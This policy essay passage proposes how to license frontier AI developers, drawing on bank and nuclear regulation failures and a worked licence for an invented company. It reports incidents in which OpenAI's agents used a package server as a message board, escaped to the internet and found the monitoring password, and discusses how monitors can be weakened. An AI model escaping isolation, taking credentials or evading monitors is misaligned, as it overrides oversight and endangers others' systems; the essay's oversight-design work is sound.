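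Supervisors were similarly reluctant to act when the bank had no chief risk officer. The previous officer left in April 2022, after supervisors and the bank had both concluded that the officer lacked the experience for so large a bank. A committee of senior risk staff, many of them new, ran the department until December. Supervisors could have cited the bank for breaking the rule that requires a chief risk officer, but chose not to because it was searching for one, even though the post stayed empty during the search.

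When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings, only one of which dealt with interest-rate risk. Supervisors had given it the top rating for capital seven months earlier. They had many warnings, but they couldn't reliably tell from the number of findings which risk would cause the bank to fail.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded more than six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressure, and it had begun to bulge. The NRC had rated the plant green, its best rating, in every category since it introduced colour ratings in 2000.

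GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, lists the signs that NRC inspectors knew about or could have seen:

- The rate of unexplained leakage rose in 1998 from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. It stayed well above the old level even after the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve.
- Workers cleaned boric acid out of the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before then, the coolers had seldom needed cleaning.
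- Filters in the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and contained rust.
- Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid itself. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown them to an inspector, who didn't remember seeing them.

Each sign had an innocent explanation. The leakage was below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, although the crack that did most of the damage probably leaked 0.025 gallons a minute. FirstEnergy made the cleaning routine, so it no longer looked like a sign of a problem. The inspectors didn't know what rust and boric acid together could mean, and they passed little of what they saw to specialists who might have known. The regional office was short of staff and busy with plants that had worse ratings. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concludes that the agency could have prevented the event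 but never combined what it already knew.

The agency lost information by treating the signs separately. Suppose one plant in 100 has hidden corrosion, and each of the four signs is five times as likely at such a plant as at a sound one. A single sign raises the probability of corrosion from 1% to about 5%, which an inspector might reasonably ignore. Four independent signs raise it to 86%. The real signs weren't fully independent, because one leaking valve could explain several of them, but even two independent signs would raise it to 20%.

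The NRC had one more chance to act. In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks, it asked operators to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until spring. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes, and if Davis-Besse was like them, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it had cracks too at (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 88%. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which nobody could get without shutting it. They let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC later estimated that the lining would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

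Repairs and replacement electricity cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, and the plant didn't restart until March 2004. The NRC's senior managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. But GAO found that the agency had no plans to improve how it spots early signs of decline or decides when to shut a plant.

At both Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank, a good rating reduced the scrutiny that might have corrected it. Supervisors examined the bank's liquidity only lightly because they had rated it strong, and the NRC spent less time on plants it considered good performers. An AI regulator could guard against this by assigning perhaps a fifth of its inspection hours by lottery, regardless of ratings. It should also give one analyst access to every inspection record, including the trivial ones, to look for combinations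 of findings that suggest a larger problem.

### When to review a licence again

A fixed review timetable is a poor fit for companies that change quickly. If a developer's computing power for training grows fourfold each year, a licence reviewed every three years will end up covering a company with 64 times the computing power it started with. The regulator should instead review the licence after every fourfold increase, which means once a year at this rate and more often if growth speeds up. The regulator should also count the computing power that runs agents inside the company, because OpenAI's agents caused trouble before release.

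To avoid the delay at Silicon Valley Bank, the regulator should start hiring supervisors before a developer grows enough to need them. If a developer's computing power keeps quadrupling each year, it will reach the level that brings closer supervision one year after it reaches a quarter of that level. The regulator should start recruiting the developer's new supervisors at the quarter mark.

The departure of key staff should also lead to a review. The licence can name the essential posts and require each to have a deputy whom the regulator has already approved. If the head of safety leaves and the deputy takes over, a short review is enough. Without an approved deputy, the developer should start no new training runs until it has one, however hard it is searching. A review should also follow if a fifth of the safety staff resign within six months, even if every senior post is still filled.

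A new kind of model is harder to define, since a developer will be tempted to call anything a small variation. The licence could list changes that an inspector can observe:

- The developer uses a training method it hasn't used before.
- Agents gain the power to change systems that they could previously only read.
- The model stops writing out its reasoning in a form that monitors can follow.
- A model takes over a safety task from people.

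The third change would have mattered in 2026, because OpenAI found much of its evidence in reasoning its models had written in plain English.

When one developer discovers a serious fault, the others should also be checked. They should have 30 days to show that they don't share it, which is how long the NRC gave reactor operators to answer its request in 2001. A developer that repairs the same thing for the third time should have to find the cause before it carries on, so that it doesn't keep treating only a symptom, as FirstEnergy did with its 28 cleanings.

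### Sanctions short of closure

A regulator whose only serious sanction is shutting a company down will hesitate to use it, especially when millions of people depend on that company. Korea's regulator can shorten a suspension because of such dependence. Intermediate sanctions let officials act earlier and on weaker evidence.

| Sanction | What the developer must do | When the regulator applies it |
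|---|---|---|
| Finding | Repair a fault by a set date, under a named executive | Any significant fault |
| Limit on growth | Add no computing power or agents | A missed deadline |
| Targeted ban | Stop the activity with the fault, such as agents' use of the internet | A second missed deadline, or immediate danger |
| Resident inspectors | Admit inspectors at its own cost and get their consent for each release | Concealment, or faults in several areas |
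| Suspension | Stop all training but keep serving existing customers | Failure to obey a ban |
| Loss of the licence | Hand the weights to the custodian and help customers move | No realistic prospect of repair |

American bank examiners can choose whether to reclassify an unresolved finding as more urgent, according to a letter to Silicon Valley Bank released by the Federal Reserve (2023). For AI, each sanction should instead take effect automatically the day after a missed deadline, unless a senior official stops it and gives the reasons in writing.

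Japan's ban on moving fuel is a good model for a targeted restriction. TEPCO kept its licence, its staff and its duty to look after the plant, but it couldn't run the two reactors, which was what it most wanted to do. Running them would have earned it an estimated 100 billion yen (about $700 million) a year, though the ban may have cost it less than that because it still lacked local consent.

Officials also need to know in advance how much proof each sanction requires, or they may wait for certainty, as the NRC did. As with a pause ordered by the person on duty, a week's pause costing $70 million is worthwhile if it has more than a 3.5% chance of preventing $2 billion of damage. Revoking the licence would cost far more and be harder to reverse, so it needs much stronger evidence. Because a mistaken pause costs $10 million a day, the developer should be able to appeal within days, but the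 pause should stay in force until someone outside the inspection team decides the appeal.

### Staff and pay for the regulator

Understaffing contributed to both American failures. Between 2016 and 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%. The NRC region responsible for Davis-Besse had no senior engineer for the plant for most of the year from June 1997, or from September 1999 to May 2000. The inspectors who were there didn't recognise the corrosion, and more of them might have missed it too, so the regulator also needs staff with the expertise to understand what they see.

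Hiring them would be expensive by government standards but cheap by the industry's. Suppose a regulator assigns 20 people to each of five developers and employs 50 specialists who work across all of them. At an average of $500,000 each, the 150 people would cost $75 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than ten hours, on average. The ordinary US civil-service pay scale stops just short of $200,000, but Congress already lets the federal banking agencies set their own pay. Developers could cover the cost through fees, as New York's law requires them to for its new office. The law should set the fees for several years at a time, so that a developer can't punish a strict regulator by lobbying each year to cut its budget.

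High pay wouldn't stop inspectors from hoping for a job at the company they inspect. The regulator could ban them from working there for two years after they leave, and pay part of their salary during that time. It should also move each team to a different developer every few years. Silicon Valley Bank's second team of supervisors saw within months what the first team had missed, but hesitated to contradict the first team. A new team should therefore write its first assessment before it reads the old ratings.

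An outside body has to inspect the regulator. The Federal Reserve's headquarters rated the San Francisco office's supervision as strong or effective every year from 2018 to 2022, but some of the staff who gave those ratings had taken part in the decisions they were rating. GAO had no part in supervising the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, so it was freer to criticise that supervision. An AI regulator should give an outside auditor its inspection records every year, including the cases in which an official stopped a sanction.

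## Deciding which developers need a licence

A regulator with enough staff to assign 20 people to each of five developers can't supervise fifty as closely, so the law has to say who needs a licence. Most proposals use one of three triggers: the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, or the company's annual spending on AI research. The choice of trigger affects what capacity requirements can add, because some triggers select companies that are already rich.

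### Computing power as the trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that it was the most suitable measure then available, partly because it correlates with a model's abilities and risks. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, which suits a licence required before training. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute only as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, and notes that this spares small companies and universities.

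A fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, raising a threshold tenfold offsets only about 20 months of growth. The EU set its threshold in 2023, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Regulators also have to take developers' compute figures largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no existing regime with an independent technical way to check them.

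### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

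Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to reason before answering. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations, the usual proposed threshold. A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Microsoft researchers put o1-mini at 100 billion weights, perhaps by mistake. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding a few months later.

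Such models get part of their ability from the computing they use while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them set their thresholds on training and none attaches a duty to running a finished model. It is also hard to define which computing counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed runs, or the computing that generated its training data. If two states answered differently, a model could need a licence in only one of them.

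A capability trigger targets the danger directly, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until its training is under way or finished. It also gives developers a reason to run fewer tests, because they need a licence only if their tests find something dangerous.

Some risks come from how a developer runs itself rather than from any one model. It might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing an important training method, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews its releases. Capacity requirements also concern the company, since they cover its money, staff and facilities, so they fit well with a company-based trigger for licensing.

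The obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to split the research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that a sham would stand out. Mislabelled spending would be harder to spot. Chinese companies labelled ordinary spending as research to get a tax cut, and a developer spending just over $1 billion on research would have a reason to label some of it as ordinary spending. Computing bills are harder to disguise than salaries, so a trigger based on compute spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest, may work better.

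The more serious objection is that dangerous systems may come from companies that spend little. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rules limited to large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with only 4 billion weights that matched o3-mini after researchers gave it a better way to use compute while answering. This trend therefore undermines spending thresholds as well as compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

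A law could combine the triggers, for example by covering any company that spends $1 billion a year or trains a single model with more than 10^26 operations. The spending threshold would catch a rich company that builds small models, and the compute threshold would catch a company that trains a huge model on donated chips. The regulator could also have the power to require a licence from a developer below both thresholds if outside testers find a dangerous ability in one of its systems. Because outsiders would do this testing, the developer would gain nothing by not testing its own systems.

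Revenue is a worse trigger because a company could spend $2 billion on a model it uses only internally and have no revenue. The venture capital firm a16z favours a revenue trigger in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. It argues correctly that small teams now build costly models and that compute or cost triggers would treat them like large companies, but it also invests in such teams.

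### What remains for a capital minimum

A company that spends $1 billion a year has evidently raised or earned that much, so a spending trigger already leaves out most of the companies that a capital minimum would exclude. But the company can't pay victims with money it has already spent. A start-up that raises $1.5 billion and spends $1.2 billion in its first year needs a licence, yet it ends the year with only $300 million. A capital minimum of $1.25 billion, the figure from the earlier example of an agent damaging another company's computers, would stop it from letting its funds fall that low.

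The theory behind capital requirements applies best to companies with little to lose, but a spending trigger would exempt most of them. For example, a company that spends $900 million and has nothing left would need no licence. The compute test would cover some of these companies, which is another reason to combine the two tests.

### What entry requirements did to child care

American states require child care centres to have a minimum number of staff per child and set educational requirements for the people who run them. The states' rules differ and change at different times, so researchers can compare the effects. V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao did this in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* (2011). They followed local markets between 1987 and 1997 and allowed for lasting differences between states. They measured quality by whether a centre had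 accreditation from a national association.

| Change in the rule | Number of centres | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One fewer infant per member of staff | Fell by about 9% to 11% | No measurable gain |
| One more year of education for directors | Fell by about 3% to 4% | Rose |

The losses were largest in poorer areas, where some parents lost a centre they could have used, while better-off parents got better care because quality improved most in richer areas. The accreditation figures also don't show what happened to children who went to an unlicensed babysitter instead. Licensing AI developers carries a similar risk, because customers who can't use a licensed small developer may turn to an unlicensed foreign one.

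Only nine states changed their staffing ratios during the ten years, so the estimate of the larger effect rests on little evidence. Accreditation also rewards qualified staff, so a rule on directors' education could improve a centre's chances of accreditation without making children safer. Still, the staffing rule shut out about three times as many centres as the education rule and achieved less. An AI regulator should therefore be more cautious about raising the required headcount than about raising the qualifications required of the person in charge.

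### New banks

Banking is a test case for how capital affects entry. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) report in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* that an average of 185 new American banks opened each year between 1960 and 2006. From 2010 to 2024, the average was less than seven.

In their statistical model, a fall of one standard deviation in the capital that new banks open with raises the number of new banks by about 45%. That means 82 more banks a year under average conditions since 1960, but only seven more under the conditions of 2023, because other forces had already reduced the expected number to 16. Technology was the most important of these forces, since large banks can now serve distant customers online. The model uses the capital banks actually opened with, which founders may have chosen to set above the legal minimum, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that minimum.

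Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, similarly estimated that at least 75% of the decline after the financial crisis would have happened without any change in regulation. Capital requirements can therefore deter a substantial share of entrants even when they are not the main reason an industry has so few entrants.

The regulator's attitude seems to matter too. OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), a table from the office that charters national banks, shows one application in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 22 by early August 2026. Banking Dive links the increase to the change of administration, but notes that most of the 2025 applicants wanted trust charters, which don't allow them to take deposits or lend. Applications for ordinary community banks have also risen, but only to eight in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

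For a frontier developer, a licence costs little compared with training. Employing sixteen people to cover three posts around the clock might cost $16 million a year, a bank guarantee for the shutdown reserve $5.4 million, and a yearly test by hired attackers $1 million. Together, these come to about $22 million, which is 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 45% of a $50 million one. Applying the same requirements to everyone would therefore barely affect the leading developers but shut out most of their smaller competitors.

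### The case against licensing AI

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the critics' case in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argue that malicious developers won't apply for a licence, so a government would have to search data centres for unlicensed training. As training gets cheaper, it would have to monitor smaller computers in more countries. The cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time, would cost less than $1 million to train. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

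Kapoor and Narayanan also think licensing would make some risks worse by leaving only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If thousands of applications run on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. Employers that use the same model may all reject the same job applicant. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may discuss, and could influence the opinions of millions of users. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits build and examine advanced models.

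The amount of surveillance a licence needs depends on its threshold. Completing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a realistic speed, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, one of which would regulate groups of just 16 H100s. A group that size would need almost 500 years to reach 10^26 operations, and inspectors would have to look for it in ordinary offices. The critics' objection is convincing against that proposal but much weaker against a licence for the largest runs.

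The critics' case gets stronger over time, though. If the compute needed for a given ability fell as fast as it did in image recognition, a developer would need only 660 chips after seven years to do what first took 29,000. Developers who publish their weights have shortened the delay further. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the leading closed ones, so a delay of "a few years" now looks optimistic for any ability that those developers can reproduce.

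A licence is therefore a poor way to keep a dangerous ability from spreading for long, though even a delay of some months is useful if hospitals and software companies use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find. A licence can do more about thefts and accidents at the developer, such as agents breaking out of a training run, because those happen regardless of what other companies publish.

### Who would write the rules

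Kapoor and Narayanan regard lobbying for licences as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that should restrain it. OpenAI was among those proposing licences for the most powerful models. Large companies already shape the technical details. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two sets of open guidelines on how to count a model's compute and cost, and one came from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents major technology companies. A regulator short of experts would probably copy these guidelines.

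Korea's refusals in 2021 protected the mobile carriers' near-monopoly, whether or not anyone intended it. Procedures can help prevent this. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which five U.S. senators introduced but Congress never passed, would have given officials 90 days to review a model before release, required them to explain any refusal, and allowed the developer to appeal. The bill also declared that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but gave entrants no way to enforce this.

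An AI licensing scheme could make each entry requirement expire after five years unless the regulator publishes evidence for keeping it. Incumbents would still have more lobbyists and data than anyone else, so someone other than the regulator should check that evidence.

### Universities and non-profits

A spending trigger exempts practically every university, but the compute test would still apply to one that trains a very large model on a government supercomputer. That university probably couldn't afford its own security team and night shift, so it should be able to rely on the supercomputer centre's. The centre could hold the licence for facilities and continuous monitoring, while the university names the scientist responsible for the run and submits the safety case.

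Non-profits should not be exempt, because a thief can steal their model weights as easily as a company's. The regulator should value donated computing at its market price. Otherwise, a non-profit could use donated computing worth billions without it counting as spending.

### Developers who publish their weights

Some of the richest companies now publish open weights. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 3.3, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released those of its reasoning model R1.

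*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) links open models to benefits for competition, privacy and science, and to a greater risk of misuse. Their developers have been more transparent on average than those of closed models. The EU exempts open models from some of its transparency duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

Publishing a model's weights changes which capacity requirements make sense. A developer that only publishes weights doesn't need a night shift to block customers or a reserve to keep a service running. It needs strong security and good testers before it publishes. The testers should try to remove the model's safeguards and retrain it for harmful tasks, since some users certainly will. If the model is no more dangerous than one anybody can already download, the regulator gains little by blocking its release.

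### Foreign developers

The Senate bill would have covered any large general-purpose model accessible to users in the United States, wherever its developer was based. The US government can enforce such a rule against a foreign company that sells access by blocking payments or forbidding American cloud providers to host the model. But it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, or inspect a laboratory in Beijing without China's consent.

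Foreign developers that sell access to their models should meet the same requirements as domestic ones, and the regulator could accept inspections by a foreign counterpart with comparable standards. If a foreign model's weights are public, the regulator could require any cloud company that hosts the model for American customers to monitor for misuse. The licence would still not cover people who download the weights and run the model themselves.

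### Companies that adapt someone else's model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually for a particular job. The Senate bill counted anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, so a hospital that fine-tuned one on its medical records would have counted as a frontier developer. Colorado's AI law, SB 205, is narrower and extends duties to those who intentionally and substantially modify a system, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*.

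The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the modification matters. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Whether a developer needs a licence should depend on what the modification does. A company that fine-tunes through the original developer's service needs no licence of its own, because the original developer can still monitor the result. A company that downloads the weights of a covered model and removes its safeguards, or trains it on dangerous biological data, should need one.

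### A graduated scheme

| Developer | What the scheme would ask |
|---|---|
| Spends over $1 billion a year, counting the whole corporate group | A full licence, with capital, a shutdown reserve, continuous staffing and tested security |
| Spends less, but trains a model above 10^26 operations | Full security and a safety case for that model; a smaller reserve and shared monitoring staff |
| University or non-profit above the compute threshold | The same, with facilities and monitoring from a licensed host |
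| Publishes weights from a covered model | Security and independent testing before release; no reserve for customer service |
| Foreign company selling access | The same as a domestic company of its size |
| Removes safeguards from a covered model or adds dangerous data | Permission for that project, with secure facilities and a named person in charge |
| Ordinary fine-tuner, or anyone below the thresholds | Nothing, unless outside tests find a dangerous ability |

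Thresholds give companies a reason to stay just below them, so the requirements should begin before a developer needs the full licence. A company that reaches half of either threshold could register, send the regulator its accounts and name its head of safety. It would then have time to hire the rest of the staff it needs, and the regulator would have time to get to know the company.

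## A worked licence for a frontier developer

Wexcombe is an invented company that would need the full licence. It has 3,000 staff and $8 billion in yearly revenue, rents all its data centres, and plans to train a model with ten times the computing power it used for its last one. The figures for Wexcombe and its licence are illustrative. A real regulator would take most such figures from the applicant's own records.

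Suppose Wexcombe's last model took 10^26 operations to train and its next will take 10^27. Training the next one would take about 290,000 H100 chips 100 days and cost $1.4 billion at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. Wexcombe has also spent $12 billion on AI in three years, so it would fall into the top tier of July's version of the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five real companies in that tier.

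*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new congressional proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and MONITOR would require approval before each release. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still adopt a licence like Wexcombe's, which covers the company instead of a single model.

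### The seven clauses

| Requirement | Clause | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Financial assurance | Hold $1.5 billion that victims could collect | Theory |
| Shutdown reserve | Place $360 million with an independent trustee before training starts | Cases only |
| Staffed posts | Keep six people on duty at all times, four of them watching AI agents | Tested |
| Examined skills | Let nobody fill those posts or maintain the monitoring software without passing a practical exam | Cases only |
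| Named executives and power to stop work | Name one executive each for training, weights and releases; let the person on duty stop a run alone | Tested for the executives; cases only for the power to stop |
| Secure facilities | List every rented site; let no more than 16 gigabytes a day leave the servers that store weights | Cases only |
| Isolated test environments | Give agents under test no route to the internet, and check this before every run | Cases only |

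"Tested" means that someone in another industry measured results under a similar requirement. For example, NuScale tested its small control-room crew in a simulator, and researchers compared banks by how much standing their risk officers had. Neither study shows that a similar requirement would make an AI developer safer.

### Money

Wexcombe spends $180 million a year on computing for training and test runs in which agents use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, so similar monitoring would cost Wexcombe $36 million a year. Suppose the monitoring cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident on other people's computers from 5% to 2%, and Wexcombe has an 80% chance of having to pay for such an accident. The monitoring is then worth buying only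 if Wexcombe has at least $1.5 billion to lose, which is $36 million divided by the three-percentage-point cut and then by 80%.

The 80% chance of having to pay is the weakest of these numbers, and a legislature can change it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that raised the chance to 95%, a minimum of about $1.26 billion would be enough.

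The licence keeps the minimum capital at $1.5 billion, although the new model is ten times larger, and doesn't let extra capital make up for a failure on any other clause. A tenfold increase would require $15 billion, nearly two years of Wexcombe's revenue, and the evidence from banks shows that capital helps companies survive, not that it makes them careful with other people's safety.

The shutdown reserve is easier to justify, because somebody will have to pay for guarding the weights if Wexcombe collapses. Computing for all its customers costs $200 million a month. A limited service for hospitals and other essential users would need a fifth of that, $40 million, plus $10 million for staff. Six months of the limited service would cost $300 million, and guarding the stored weights for a further year at $5 million a month would bring the total to $360 million, about 16 days of revenue.

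If the developer rents its data centres, a landlord who isn't getting paid may switch off the servers or refuse to let the guards in. Each data-centre contract must therefore oblige the landlord to keep the machines running and admit the custodian for as long as the trustee pays the rent.

### People

Wexcombe's monitoring software raises 240 alerts a day that a person must check, which takes 15 minutes each on average. That is 60 hours of work a day, or two and a half people around the clock. Three people on duty could cover that work, but alerts come in bunches, so some would have to wait. If alerts arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, standard queueing formulas show that 26% would wait over half an hour with three people on duty and under 2% with four.

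The limit is half an hour because OpenAI now works to a similar one. Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff must pause the run unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Wexcombe needs four people on agents, one guarding the weights and one dealing with misuse by customers. Filling these six posts takes 32 employees. If the larger model doubles the number of alerts, meeting the same waiting limit would require seven people on agents, which raises the total to 48 employees. The clause should therefore fix the waiting limit and adjust the headcount to meet it.

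Staff also need to know whether the monitoring software is working. Under Part 53, nuclear plants must automatically show operators when a safety system is bypassed, according to eCFR. Wexcombe needs an equivalent display, because a screen without alerts could mean either that the agents are behaving as intended or that the monitor is off.

The federal training rule for nuclear plants, reprinted by FindLaw, covers electricians, mechanics and instrument technicians as well as shift supervisors. Wexcombe's exam likewise covers the 20 engineers who maintain the monitoring software. The clause limits candidates to two attempts a year because someone who spots only half of the misconduct planted in agents' records has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt but a 43% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

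The three named executives may not hold conflicting jobs. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that OpenAI would replace the head of safety post with an executive in charge of both research and safety. Wexcombe couldn't do that, because the same person would be responsible for finishing a model and deciding whether it is safe to release.

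The person on duty has the power to stop a run. Stopping all 290,000 chips for six hours wastes $3.5 million, which is very little compared with a $2 billion accident. Developers have sometimes slowed down without a law requiring it, as OpenAI did with its Astra model in August. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that six months earlier Anthropic had rolled back its own commitment to pause training. Wexcombe couldn't drop a licence condition that way.

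### Rented buildings and isolated tests

If Wexcombe splits the tenfold increase in computing evenly between more weights and more training text, the number of weights grows from 1 trillion to about 3.2 trillion. At one byte each, they take up 3,200 gigabytes, and a thief might compress them to half that. With a limit of 16 gigabytes a day, stealing the compressed copy would take 100 days.

That limit can't apply to the servers that answer customers. If all of Wexcombe's revenue came from selling text at $5 per million tokens, those servers would send out about 17,500 gigabytes a day, enough to hide 11 compressed copies of the weights. Software on those servers must instead check that all output is ordinary text in reply to a recorded request. This is harder to do, and a clever thief might get past it.

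Because Wexcombe doesn't own its buildings, its licence must also set terms for its contracts with landlords. Those contracts have to give inspectors access and name every employee of the landlord who can touch the machines. The list of sites includes foreign ones, in line with the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers report large data centres and large computing jobs abroad.

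*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on nuclear licensing to argue that frontier developers will need air-gapping (keeping a system off outside networks). The support comes from recent incidents rather than from a comparison of companies with and without air-gapping. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

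The OpenAI incident shows what an isolation clause has to include. OpenAI's agents first used Artifactory, a tool that stores software packages, as a message board, and later reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in it. Supplying agents with stored packages is therefore safe only if the package server, like the agents, has no internet connection, and if agents can read from it but not write to it. Agents must also have no access to the password for the monitoring software, because OpenAI's agents found that password among 956 stored secrets, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

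### How Wexcombe could cheat

| Requirement | Proof the applicant supplies | Cheapest way to fake it | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial assurance | Audited accounts and a guarantee from any parent company | Borrow the money for the last day of the quarter | Bank balances on dates that the regulator chooses afterwards |
| Shutdown reserve | Trust deed and landlords' signed consent | Pledge the same money to a lender | Lenders and the trustee answer the regulator directly; the trustee pays one day's rent in a drill |
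| Staffed posts | Rosters and three months of response times | Make the monitor less sensitive, so that it raises fewer alerts | The regulator plants incidents that ought to set it off |
| Examined skills | Results from outside examiners | Coach candidates on old questions | New cases at every sitting |
| Named executives and power to stop work | Signed duties, pay contracts and a list of past stops | Tie the safety executive's bonus to launch dates | The regulator reads the contract and interviews people who stopped a run |
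| Secure facilities | List of sites and of every copy of the weights | Leave a badly protected site off the list | Rent invoices that don't match the declared sites |
| Isolated test environments | Records of escape tests on earlier runs | Build a clean environment for the inspector | The regulator chooses a live run and tests that |

The invoice check works because a large training run is expensive. If Wexcombe's declared model needs $1.4 billion of computing and its listed sites account for only $1.1 billion, Wexcombe is either training a smaller model than it declared or using a site it hasn't listed.

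Making the monitor less sensitive is the trick most likely to succeed, since it also saves staff time and an honest engineer might do it to reduce false alarms. The regulator should therefore plant some incidents that are only slightly suspicious. The company should also need the regulator's approval before changing the monitor's settings by more than an agreed amount.

### The headcount that the licence leaves out

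An eighth clause might require 10% of the staff, or 300 people, to work on safety and hold a technical degree. Wexcombe has 120 safety staff, so it would need 180 more. At $1 million each, they would cost $180 million a year, compared with about $76 million in total for the monitoring, the 32 people on shift, a bank guarantee for the reserve and a yearly test by hired attackers.

The evidence doesn't justify that expense. Korea's minimum of eight technical staff didn't prevent basic failures at the carriers, stricter staffing ratios closed child care centres without a measurable gain in quality, and the NRC withdrew its degree rule for lack of evidence. Wexcombe could also move 180 engineers onto the safety register in an afternoon. The one real benefit of a minimum would be to stop managers from gradually shrinking the team, but requiring them to justify each cut in writing does this without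 fixing a number.

### Half the safety team resigns

In one month, 60 of Wexcombe's 120 safety staff leave. They are 16 of the 32 people who work shifts, 10 of the 20 who maintain the monitoring software, and 34 who design tests, do research or write safety cases. Real departures have been smaller but frequent. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic in one week in February.

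The first consequence comes on about the twelfth day, when the 24th person resigns. A fifth of the safety staff have now left, which triggers a review. Wexcombe may not start a new training run until the regulator finishes the review.

By the end of the month, the 16 remaining shift workers can cover only three of the six posts. One person has to guard the weights and another has to deal with misuse, which leaves one to watch the agents. A single person can handle only about 11 alerts a day within the waiting limit, instead of 240, so Wexcombe has to suspend almost all its agents. If the tenfold model is still in its first stage of training, which involves no agents, that run can continue under guard. The later stage, in which the model learns by carrying out tasks, has to wait.

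Wexcombe could try to fill the gaps with product engineers. This would be hard for the shift posts, whose holders must pass an exam, but the clause requires no exam for the other 34. For several months, the engineers in those posts might produce documents that look the same as their predecessors' but are worse, and probably only an experienced outside reviewer would notice.

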